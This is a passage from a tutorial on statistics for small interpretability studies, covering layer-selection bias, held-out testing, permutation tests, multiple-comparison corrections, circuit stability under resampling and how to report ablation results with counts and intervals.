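The salmon's problem also arises when a researcher tries an intervention at every layer and reports the best one. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the intervention has a true success rate of 50% at each, and the results at different layers are independent. On 20 items, a given layer reaches 75% or more (at least 15 successes) with probability 2.1%. The probability that at least one of the 32 does so is

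$$1-(1-0.0207)^{32}=0.49.$$

On average, the best layer's observed rate is 73%. The Wilson interval for 15 of 20 is 53% to 89%, which doesn't contain the true rate of 50%. The formula is correct for a layer chosen in advance, but not for a layer chosen because it has the highest observed rate of 32.

Increasing the number of items from 20 to 40 lowers the chance that some layer reaches 75% from 49% to 3.5%. Testing more combinations raises this chance. If the researcher also tries five intervention strengths, and all 160 combinations of layer and strength are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 75% with 20 items is 96%.

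Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces the problem. If the layers form eight blocks of four and the layers within a block always agree, there are only eight independent chances, and the probability falls to 15%. If all 32 layers agree on every item, it is 2.1%, as for a single layer. Real models lie between these extremes, and a researcher can't say where without measuring the correlation between layers.

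The same thing may have happened in the invented study. If the team tried thirty independent layers, each with a true success rate of 40%, there is an 81% chance that the best one succeeded on at least 14 of the 24 prompts.

A search over features usually involves many more candidates than a search over layers. Suppose a researcher searches 16,384 features for one that is active on the ten prompts with some property and inactive on the ten without it. If each feature has an even chance of fitting this pattern on each prompt, about three features will fit it on at least 18 of the 20 prompts by chance. Correlation between features doesn't change this expected number, but it makes the matches more likely to come in clusters.

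The control has to go through the same selection as the intervention. If the team picks the best of thirty layers for its chosen direction, it should also pick the best of thirty for each random direction. Comparing the chosen direction at its best layer with a random direction at one fixed layer would favour the chosen direction even if the two were equally effective.

### Choosing on some items, reporting on others

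The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using one set of items and measure its success rate on another. The second set was not used to choose the layer, so the usual intervals are valid again.

Splitting a small set of prompts widens the confidence interval. With 12 of the 24 prompts held out, 7 successes give a Wilson interval of 32% to 81%, compared with 39% to 76% for 14 of 24. It is usually better to use all the original prompts for exploration, fix the layer, strength and scoring rule, and then write new prompts for the test.

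Held-out items must not be near-copies of the others, so each family of related items has to stay on one side of the split. In an experiment described on LessWrong, Bogdan (2025) recorded the residual stream at every token while a small model answered 50 exam questions. He split the 10,000 or more tokens at random into training and test sets, and trained a simple probe to identify which of the 50 responses each token came from. The probe was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Bogdan suspects an error because the figure is so high. Another kind of classifier reached 65%. With such a split, a probe meant to detect wrong answers could do well just by recognising responses from its training set.

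A team that can't write new prompts can use nested cross-validation. For the invented study, this means:

1. Set aside one family.
2. Find the layer with the highest success rate on the other 18 prompts.
3. Record that layer's results on the six prompts in the family set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other families, and combine the 24 results.

If the team also derives the direction from its prompts, it has to rederive it in each round without using the family set aside. The combined rate estimates how well the whole procedure works on a new family, which may differ from the success rate of any particular layer. Reporting which layers the rounds selected is also useful. If they were 12, 13, 12 and 27, the data don't identify a best layer. The rounds share most of their prompts, so an ordinary interval for the combined rate is only approximate.

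Bootstrapping only the winning layer's results doesn't help, because the resamples start from a rate that is already too high.

### A permutation test that repeats the selection

A permutation test can use all 24 prompts to test whether the best layer's advantage is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the team ran both the chosen direction and a random direction at every layer. If the two directions are equally effective, swapping their results on any prompt makes no systematic difference. The team therefore swaps the results on each prompt with 50% probability, finds the best layer in the swapped data and records its advantage. It repeats this 10,000 times, then compares the best layer's advantage in the real data with the recorded values.

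```python
# chosen, control: 0/1 integer arrays with one row per layer, one column per prompt
diff = chosen - control
observed = diff.sum(axis=1).max()

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
signs = rng.choice([-1, 1], size=(10_000, diff.shape[1]))
best = (signs @ diff.T).max(axis=1)
p = (1 + (best >= observed).sum()) / (len(best) + 1)
```

Each swap applies to all layers at once, which preserves the correlation between them. The test is therefore stricter when the layers behave differently than when they are nearly copies of each other. To account for families, the team would swap whole families instead of individual prompts, but four families again allow too few arrangements for a significant result.

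The team has to repeat the layer selection for each permutation. If it picks layer 17 first and then permutes only that layer's results, it gets roughly the same p-value as if it had never looked at the other layers.

A permutation test for a probe shuffles the labels many times, and each time retrains the probe at every layer and takes the best accuracy. The shuffle has to come before any step that uses the labels. Bogdan recommends permutation tests for any unusual analysis, because they can reveal errors that even careful reviewers would miss.

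The test shows only whether some layer has an effect. The observed rate at the best layer is still biased upward, so an unbiased estimate requires held-out items.

### Corrections for multiple tests

If a team has a separate p-value for each layer, it can correct them directly:

- **Bonferroni** multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, however the tests are correlated.
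- **Holm** multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that isn't significant. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds at least as much.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits a list of candidate features that the team will check later, and is too lenient for a claim about one best feature.

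If the invented team did try thirty layers, the Bonferroni correction raises its exact p-value from 0.021 to 0.64. Even ten wins out of ten disagreements wouldn't have been significant, because the smallest possible exact p-value would be 0.002 and thirty tests require 0.0017. The team would have needed eleven out of eleven. Small studies have too little power to correct for many tests, so a team with 24 prompts is better off choosing one layer in advance than correcting for thirty.

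Bonferroni is needlessly strict when tests are strongly correlated, as they usually are for neighbouring layers. Arawjo tested eleven strategies for comparing several conditions on the same items. The Romano-Wolf procedure, which uses resampling to account for the correlation, performed best with 30 or more items but was unstable with fewer than about 20. For studies with fewer than 30 items, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm for comparing every condition with every other. Shaffer's procedure is also safer when any condition has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures.

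Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals on several differences at once. It widens each interval so that all of them contain their true differences about 95% of the time. With three differences, each one needs a 98.3% interval.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the team ran, including those it left out of the paper. If the team tried thirty layers at each of five strengths and reports only the thirty results at the best strength, the correction has to cover all 150 tests.

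The layer with the highest success rate may also be no better than the second best. Suppose layers 17 and 18 succeed on 14 and 12 of the 24 prompts, and disagree on four. Layer 17 then succeeds on three of those four and layer 18 on one, which gives an exact p-value of 0.63. A plot of the success rate at every layer is more informative than reporting only which layer did best.

### P-values between 0.01 and 0.05

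The invented study's p-value of 0.021 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Bogdan advises interpretability researchers not to settle for p = 0.02, because real effects tend to produce much smaller p-values. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level, only about a quarter of its significant p-values will be between 0.01 and 0.05. If most of a paper's p-values are in that range, he would treat the paper as weak evidence at best.

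In simulations, 26% of significant p-values fell between 0.01 and 0.05, and an ordinary calculation for a normally distributed estimate gives the same figure. The share depends on the study's chance of detecting the effect. If that chance is only 50%, which is common in small studies, the share rises to 46%. A single p-value of 0.02 is therefore unremarkable for a real effect in a study of 24 prompts.

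A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is still some evidence of an effect. With no effect, 4% of studies produce a p-value in this range. With a real effect and an 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold, 21% do, about five times as many. For p-values below 0.01, the ratio is 59. But the factor of five assumes that the team ran only one test, and a search over thirty layers would easily cancel it out.

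Bogdan also cites replication attempts in psychology. Results with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, while those between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated only 28% of the time. Interpretability may be different because researchers can rerun a model, which psychologists can't do with their participants.

He recommends collecting more data and aiming for p < 0.001, because data in interpretability are usually easy to collect. This is good advice for runs and tokens, but hand-written prompts take more work to produce.

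Adding data until the result is significant is also a form of selection. Bogdan says that testing after every observation, up to 100, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 12%, and he suggests a stricter threshold to compensate. That estimate may be too low, because for normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, a two-sided test after every observation, starting with the first, gives a rate of about 37%. A team that adds prompts after seeing p = 0.02 can avoid the problem by analysing the new prompts separately.

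The most detailed objection in the comments is to Bogdan's claim, elsewhere in the post, that researchers can mostly ignore the assumptions behind statistical tests, apart from independence and outliers. A commenter replied that this isn't true of correlations. The usual interval for a correlation can be far too narrow or too wide when the data aren't normally distributed, and the simulations Bogdan relied on covered only unrelated variables. Bogdan answered that he had usually made the point about t-tests that compare two groups, and suggested correlating ranks instead. The commenter suggested a percentile bootstrap, which also has problems with a few dozen items.

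## Resampling the data behind a circuit

A circuit is a list of the connections in a model that researchers credit with a behaviour, so it can't be reported with a margin of error the way a single number can. Researchers can still find out how much the list depends on their prompts by resampling the prompts and rerunning the whole search.

### How a search chooses connections

The components in most circuits are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A connection, or edge, links one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, has 32,491 edges. A typical search takes three steps:

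1. Score every edge on every item. With $x$ as the clean prompt and $x'$ as the corrupted one, the score is
$$S(e,x,x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$
where $M_e$ is the value that edge $e$ carries and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as a logit difference.
2. Average each edge's scores over the items.
3. Keep the edges with the highest averages.

The third step either keeps or drops each edge, so a small difference in score can change the circuit. Suppose the edge just above the cut-off has a true average score of 1.00, the edge just below it has 0.95, and each edge's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean. If the two edges' scores are unrelated, averages over 24 independent items will rank them in the wrong order 36% of the time, and averages over 1,000 items about 1% of the time. With 24 items, each average has a standard error of only about 10%, which would be acceptable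 if the average were the reported result. But a circuit usually has several edges near the cut-off, so some of them will probably enter or leave the circuit whenever the prompts change.

A standard deviation of half the mean is realistic. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks and found that an edge's standard deviation across items was often close to half its mean. Exact scoring takes two runs of the model per edge and item, or 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts, so most researchers approximate it. Edge attribution patching estimates the score by multiplying the change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that value. With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the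 chance of a wrong order in the 24-item example rises from 36% to 43%.

### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Suppose a team resamples its prompts three times and gets these circuits:

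| Resample | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, f |
| 2 | a, b, c, e, g |
| 3 | a, b, d, f, g |

The first two circuits share three edges out of seven, so their index is 0.43. The first and third share four out of six (0.67), and the second and third share three out of seven (0.43). The mean pairwise overlap is 0.51, even though edges a and b appear in all three circuits.

The index is lower than the share of edges that two circuits have in common, because each exchanged edge removes one from the intersection and adds one to the union. Two circuits of equal size share $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges, which is 72% for an index of 0.56 and 89% for 0.80. The index also changes in large steps when circuits are small. Exchanging one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers it from 1 to 0.75.

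### Three tasks, three models, 100 resamples

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, using three standard tasks. The model has to name the person who receives something in the first task (as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John), match a verb to its subject in the second, and complete a range of years with a later year in the third. The researchers used a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

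They drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole search on each. They also ran it on freshly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, on paraphrased prompts. Their appendix gives the mean pairwise Jaccard index for eight of the nine combinations of task and model:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
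| Later year | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Recipient's name | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient's name | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Recipient's name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
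| **Average** | | **0.56** | **0.79** | **0.80** |

The averages in the last row cover different sets of tasks. For the five combinations that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. GPT-2 small's perfect score on verb agreement is for a circuit with one edge.

As a tentative guideline, Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only the one-edge circuit in the table meets this guideline. They stress that the field still has to discuss where to set the threshold. A single threshold is awkward partly because exchanging one edge lowers the index more in a small circuit than in a large one. Without resampling, their method found seven edges for the recipient's name in each of the Llama models. Exchanging one of seven edges is enough to fall below the threshold, while a circuit of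 100 edges can exchange eleven and still be at 0.80.

The search settings mattered at least as much as the data. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, seven configurations produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical of the seven was as low as 0.09. In GPT-2 small, the team varied the resampling and all the settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the same task. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Only four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the list of frequencies, but a figure caption gives seven.

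The paper lists several limitations. The circuits all come from one family of search methods, the exact scores cover only GPT-2 small, and the three tasks follow unusually clear rules. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even if the most important edges stay the same. The instability doesn't prove that a model has no unique circuit for a task, because some of it may be noise that more data or better approximations would remove.

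### Do duplicated items explain the lower bootstrap figure?

Circuits found on bootstrap datasets differed from each other more than circuits found on fresh datasets did, which is odd. A resample contains on average about 63% of the original items, and duplicates fill the remaining places. The paper doesn't discuss whether this loss of variety makes the circuits less stable, but the reasoning below suggests that it explains little of the gap.

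When applied to an average, the bootstrap imitates new data by drawing some examples more than once. The bootstrap standard error of an average is only slightly smaller than the usual one, so an edge's average score should differ between two resamples about as much as between two new datasets of the same size. The selection step could change this a little, but it seems unlikely to lower the overlap from 0.79 to 0.56.

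A difference between the datasets is a more likely cause. Méloux and colleagues report each circuit's error, the share of items on which its output differs from the full model's. For the recipient's name in the instruction-tuned Llama, the error was 69% under the bootstrap and 22% on fresh data. But it was also 69% when they ran the search once without resampling, so resampling can't have caused the high error. The fresh datasets were apparently easier for the circuits, and they may also have been larger, which alone would raise the overlap.

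A team can test whether duplicates affect the overlap by repeatedly drawing a random half of its items without replacement. A half contains no duplicates, but its average varies about as much as the average of a bootstrap resample, by the subset formula given earlier. If random halves give the same overlap as the bootstrap, the duplicates are not affecting the result.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

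Low overlap between circuits weakens a claim about particular edges, but it may not weaken a claim about how the model does the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently.

Their main task is pure copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The rule stays the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they generated three fresh datasets per condition and extracted a circuit from each, for a total of 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes an edge whenever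 doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold.

Two circuits from the same frequency band had a mean overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. So fresh data doesn't guarantee a high overlap either, even when each search uses 1,050 sequences. The overlap between circuits from different bands was slightly lower, by 0.013 to 0.032.

The circuits' performance hardly depended on which dataset the team drew from a band. A circuit's accuracy on another dataset from the same band was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own dataset. The team also added the edges found only in one band's circuits to the edges that all the conditions shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99%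 of the circuits' performance.

Redundancy would explain this. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer and either is sufficient. If ACDC starts with the first route, removing it barely changes the output, so ACDC drops it and must then keep the second. If it starts with the second, it keeps the first. The two resulting circuits share no edges on that part of the task, although they do the same job.

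To check that the test could detect a real difference, the team also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model has to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits transferred almost perfectly between datasets, but the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

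The evidence for a single mechanism is good but not complete. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues plausibly attribute this gap to the larger size of the rarer words' circuits, but it still means the circuits were not fully interchangeable. They also swapped the model's internal activity between frequency bands and found that the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. These swaps worked best in the last quarter of the layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so they are weaker evidence of how it did so. The study covers one model family and two tasks, with fewer checks on the second task, verb agreement.

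Instability can still be a problem despite this result. Most of the copying circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, but some of the Llama circuits in the bootstrap study disagreed with the full model on most items. Circuits that differ and fail to reproduce the model's behaviour can't be evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Tests of one fixed circuit

An earlier approach takes the circuit as given and tests whether it has the properties a circuit should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

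- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the items.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

They applied these to two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models.

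| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Recipient's name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with random ones and describe the four discovered circuits as far from random, so the failures don't mean the circuits are worthless.

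A pass needs more careful interpretation in a small study, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant evidence against it. The equivalence test allows any split between 40% and 60%. In a simple binomial version with ten items, the circuit fails only if the full model wins on at least nine. If the full model's true win rate is 80%, the circuit still passes 62% of the time. With 100 items, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

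A circuit paper needs both these tests and the bootstrap. The bootstrap can show whether other prompts would have produced a different circuit, which these tests can't, but it doesn't show whether any of the circuits is good.

### What to report for a circuit

**Overlap under resampling.** The team should repeat the entire search on each resample, including any step that chooses a threshold or a circuit size. It should report the mean pairwise Jaccard index, the range of circuit sizes and the number of items. A hundred resamples give 4,950 pairs of circuits, but n is still the number of independent items. If the prompts come in families, the team should resample whole families. With four families, as in the invented study, leaving out each family in turn and showing all four circuits is more informative.

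A paper can report **how often the search selects each edge**. In the three-resample example, this would show that a and b appear in every circuit and e in only one. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, groups edges by whether they were selected in over 90%, 50–90% or under 50% of runs, and finds that circuits become steadily more stable as the dataset grows. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the search settings instead of the data. Of the edges it considered, 2.5% appeared under all 25 configurations and 73% under fewer than half.

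An edge's selection frequency describes how the search behaves on data like these, so a frequency of 60% does not mean the edge has a 60% probability of belonging to the true circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the edges that most of them select. That is sensible when each search takes a lot of compute (their 75 took about 736 GPU-hours), but an edge that the search selects only 30% of the time still has a 22% chance of appearing in two or more of three. The team should also test the majority circuit, since no single search produced it.

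The spread of an edge's score is also useful, as long as the interval is computed correctly. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that 9.1% of edges in one experiment and 6.5% in another changed sign across ten samples, so they seemed to help the task in some samples and hurt it in others. To filter out such edges, the researchers bootstrap each edge's score and compute an interval from the standard deviation across resamples divided by the square root of the number of resamples. But that standard deviation is already the standard error. The extra division makes the interval about a third of the proper width with their ten resamples, and more resamples would shrink it towards zero. The filter may still improve circuits in practice, but its intervals don't show how much an edge's score would vary with new prompts.

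Each bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the items, or about nine of 24 independent prompts. A team can run the circuit search on each resample and test the resulting circuit on the omitted items. The score from a single resample is noisy, but the average over resamples shows whether the search finds circuits that work on prompts it did not use.

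## Writing up a small-sample result and reading someone else's

The abstract of the invented study still reads, "ablating the direction removes the behaviour in 58% of cases." The team now has family counts, intervals and a control, so it can replace that sentence without making the abstract much longer.

### Before and after

Suppose the behaviour is refusing a request, and the team chose layer 17 using a separate set of prompts. It then wrote 31 English requests from four templates, and the unmodified model refused 24 of them, six from each template. The sampling temperature was zero, so running a request again would give the same answer. The abstract could then say:

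> Ablating the direction removed refusals on 14 of 24 requests built from four templates, compared with 6 of 24 for a random direction. Eleven of the 14 came from two of the templates.

The main text has room for the rest:

> The unmodified model refused 24 of 31 English requests, and we report results only for those 24, six from each of four templates. Ablating the direction at layer 17, which we chose using separate prompts, removed the refusal on 14 of the 24 (58%). The counts by template were 6/6, 5/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and leaving out one template at a time gives rates from 44% to 72%. The 95% interval is 42–75% for new requests from these templates (t-interval, variation within templates only) and 20–89% for new templates (Wilson, n = 4). Ablating one random direction at the same layer removed the refusal on 6 of the same 24 requests. The difference is 33 points, with a 95% interval of 7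 to 54 if the requests are independent (Bonett-Price) and −15 to 82 for new templates (t-interval on the four template differences).

The new abstract uses "removed" instead of "removes" because the present tense would imply a claim about requests in general, not just what happened on these ones. The team should avoid the present tense because the last interval includes zero.

If the team had chosen layer 17 because it did best on these 24 requests, the team would have to say so in both versions and give the number of layers it tried.

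Calin-Jageman and Cumming (2019), in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, rewrite published claims in a similar way. Their article introduced new author guidelines at the journal eNeuro that ask for effect sizes with intervals. In one of their examples, 35 people took caffeine after studying some pictures and 38 took a placebo. The caffeine group remembered more the next day (p = 0.049), and the original paper concluded that "caffeine administration enhances memory consolidation in humans". Calin-Jageman and Cumming restate this as an estimated improvement of 31%, with an interval of 0.2% to 62%. They would conclude at most that caffeine probably doesn't impair memory consolidation.

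As they point out, the interval is another way of writing the same t-test, but it is much harder to write a confident sentence about "0.2% to 62%" than about "p = 0.049".

### A results table and a plot of every item

The table should also include the counts for the control. Suppose the random direction's six successes came from templates A, B and C, two from each.

| Template | Chosen direction | Random direction | Chosen direction, without this template |
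|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/6 | 2/6 | 44% |
| B | 5/6 | 2/6 | 50% |
| C | 2/6 | 2/6 | 67% |
| D | 1/6 | 0/6 | 72% |
| All | 14/24 (58%) | 6/24 (25%) | – |
| 95% interval, new requests from these templates | 42–75% | 6–44% | – |
| 95% interval, new templates | 20–89% | 5–70% | – |

With 24 yes-or-no results per condition, the figure can show all of them. A filled circle is a request on which the refusal disappeared, and the same position on the left and right is the same request:

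```
             Chosen direction     Random direction
Template A   ● ● ● ● ● ●          ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○
Template B   ● ● ● ● ● ○          ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○
Template C   ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○          ● ○ ● ○ ○ ○
Template D   ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○          ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

This figure lets a reader count the nine requests on which only the chosen direction worked and the one on which only the random direction worked. McNemar's test uses only these two counts. A bar chart of 58% and 25% with error bars would take up more space and omit them.

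For numerical effects, Calin-Jageman and Cumming recommend an "estimation plot". It shows each participant as a small circle and each group's mean as a large one with its interval. The difference between the means has its own axis and interval, so readers don't have to judge it from two overlapping error bars. An ablation study measures every prompt under both conditions, so it can also plot one difference per prompt, coloured by family.

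### What goes where

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| Abstract | k/n, the kind of prompt, the number of families, the control's count, and any strong dependence on one family or item |
| Main text | Population claimed, exclusions, how the team chose the layer and strength, interval with its method and n, results table, plot of every item |
| Appendix | Full prompts or templates, scoring rule, all layers and strengths tried, results with and without the dominant item, borderline gradings |
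| Released data | One row per item and condition, with the item's family |

The released data matter most, because readers can use them to reconstruct almost everything else. Arawjo's evalstats package reads a spreadsheet with one row for each item and condition, plus a column for the run if there were several. The invented team would add the family and the result of the exclusion test:

```
item,family,condition,run,baseline_refused,refusal_removed
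A1,A,chosen,1,1,1
A1,A,random,1,1,1
A3,A,chosen,1,1,1
A3,A,random,1,1,0
A7,A,,,0,
```

The last row is an excluded request, which the unmodified model answered. The file has only 55 rows, including all seven excluded requests. For a numerical measure, the file should contain the raw score as well as any yes-or-no result the team derived from it, so readers can try another cut-off.

A study of refusals may involve requests that are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 guidance page *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding dangerous test items and describing how the evaluators created and validated them, with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. The invented team could remove the text of its requests and still release all 55 rows, since the identifiers, family labels and outcomes reveal nothing dangerous.

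The institute also suggests keeping part of every benchmark private, so that developers don't train future models on it. That is less of a concern for a study of one finished model, but it matters if the team wants to reuse the prompts on later models.

### When to leave out the percentage, and the cut-off at 15

With fewer than about 20 items, a count is usually clearer without a percentage. A reader who sees "5 of 6" knows that one more failure would have made it 4 of 6, while "83%" could come from a study of any size. Percentages are useful for comparing groups of different sizes, such as 5 of 6 and 14 of 24, but the counts should come first. Decimal places add nothing in a small study. Writing 58.3% for 14 of 24 implies precision to a tenth of a percentage point, when each item is worth about four points.

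Leaving out the interval is harder to justify, although Arawjo's package omits it for samples of fewer than 15 items. Arawjo chose this cut-off partly to limit the scope of the simulations, and gives two other reasons. Keeping false positives at the intended rate without losing the power to detect real differences is hardest at around 15 items. Another team had found that a method for correcting AI-graded scores works poorly with very few human labels.

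Both reasons apply to comparisons and graded scores, but neither is an argument against a Wilson interval for a single success rate. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues described earlier, the Wilson interval's coverage was close to the stated level even with three items. If a paper reports 5 of 6 without an interval, many readers will remember 83%. If it also reports the interval, 44% to 97%, they can see that the intervention may fail on half of such prompts.

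The strongest argument for a cut-off is that an interval can make six hand-picked prompts look like a proper sample. But 60 hand-picked prompts have the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to say how the team chose them.

With fewer than 15 items, a sensible policy is to report the count and its Wilson interval and leave out p-values. With five prompts or fewer, an exact two-sided paired test can't reach p < 0.05, because even five wins out of five give 0.0625. For numerical effects, a t-interval on so few items relies heavily on the effects being roughly normal, so the paper should also list every value, which takes only one line for eight items.

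### Checking a paper that gives only a percentage

A reader can often work out the missing information:

1. Find n, and check whether it counts prompts or runs. If the main text doesn't say, the figure captions, appendix or code may.
2. Multiply the percentage by n and round to the nearest whole number. This is k.
3. Check that k/n rounds back to the published percentage.
4. Compute the Wilson interval for k/n.
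5. Read the prompts in the appendix and group those that share a template, topic or source. Count successes by family if the paper gives results for each prompt, and in any case use the number of families as n for a claim about new families.

The third step is the GRIM check, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Nick Brown and James Heathers devised it to find impossible averages in psychology papers. It works because a success rate on n items can take only n + 1 values. With ten items, the rate must be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

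```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

def possible_counts(percent, n, decimals=0):
    half = 0.5 * 10**-decimals
    return [k for k in range(n + 1)
            if abs(100 * k / n - percent) <= half + 1e-9]

possible_counts(83, 6)      # [5]
possible_counts(83, 10)     # []
binomtest(5, 6).proportion_ci(method="wilson")    # 0.44 to 0.97
```

Suppose a paper reports that an intervention "succeeded in 83% of cases". If n is 6, then k is 5, because 5/6 is 83.3%, and the Wilson interval is 44% to 97%. If the appendix shows that the six prompts come from two templates, three from each, then n is 2 for a claim about new templates, and the interval widens to 24% to 99%.

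If n is 10, 83% is impossible. Eight successes would be 80% and nine would be 90%. This doesn't mean that anyone invented the number, because there are several innocent explanations:

- The researchers ran each prompt three times and counted 25 successes in 30 runs.
- They excluded four prompts, and the true count is 5 of 6.
- They averaged two families equally. If one family had 4 successes in 4 and the other 4 in 6, the average is 83%, although the pooled rate is 80%.
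- They gave partial credit, so the figure is an average score and not a success rate.
- Someone made a typing error.

These explanations lead to different intervals. For a result of 25 of 30 runs, n = 30 gives an interval of 66% to 93%, which is too narrow for a claim about new prompts. The same rate with n = 10 gives 52% to 96%, which is the safer choice if the paper doesn't report how the runs were distributed. A reader who can't tell which explanation applies should ask the authors.

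A standard error can also reveal what the researchers counted. Rearranging the usual formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{SE}^2}.$$

If a paper with ten prompts reports 83% with a standard error of 3.8 points, the formula gives an n of about 98. The researchers probably ran each prompt ten times and treated the 100 results as independent.

If a paper doesn't give n, the percentages can narrow it down. For n below 30, 83% is possible only with 6, 12, 18, 23, 24 or 29 items. Two percentages from the same prompts narrow it further. The invented study's 58% and 25% are both possible only with 12 or 24 items, if n is below 30.

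Passing the check is weak evidence that a number is correct. With 24 items, about a quarter of all whole-number percentages are possible, so a random typing error has a fair chance of passing. With 100 or more items, every whole-number percentage is possible, so the check is useless unless the paper gives decimals. The check doesn't apply to logit differences or other continuous measurements, because their averages can take any value, but it does work for averages of whole-number ratings. For example, twelve ratings can't average 3.51, because totals of 42 and 43 give averages of 3.50 and 3.58.

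### What current guidance asks for

Official reporting guidance covers evaluations of model capabilities or behavior, not interpretability. Most of it still applies, because an ablation study also summarizes results on a set of prompts as a rate.

In January 2026, NIST announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its last part covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes that part's recommendations. Evaluators should account for both the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. According to the draft, changes in prompt format may cause variation that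 the statistical analysis doesn't capture. For the same reason, results from four templates may not apply to a fifth.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report variation between runs for each task as well. An agent with a 70% success rate may always fail on the same 30% of tasks, or it may fail on different tasks each time. Developers can investigate a fixed set of failures, but unpredictable ones are much harder to fix. The same distinction is useful for an ablation, and readers can make it using the run column in the released data.

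The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. The page doesn't name a method, but these are the limits of the Wilson interval (the Wald interval would be 76% to 90%). The institute then compares this model with one that scores 87 and says that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. Requiring that intervals not overlap is generally too strict a test, but the conclusion is correct for these scores. Even if the second model got right everything the first did plus four more questions, the exact paired p-value would be 0.125.

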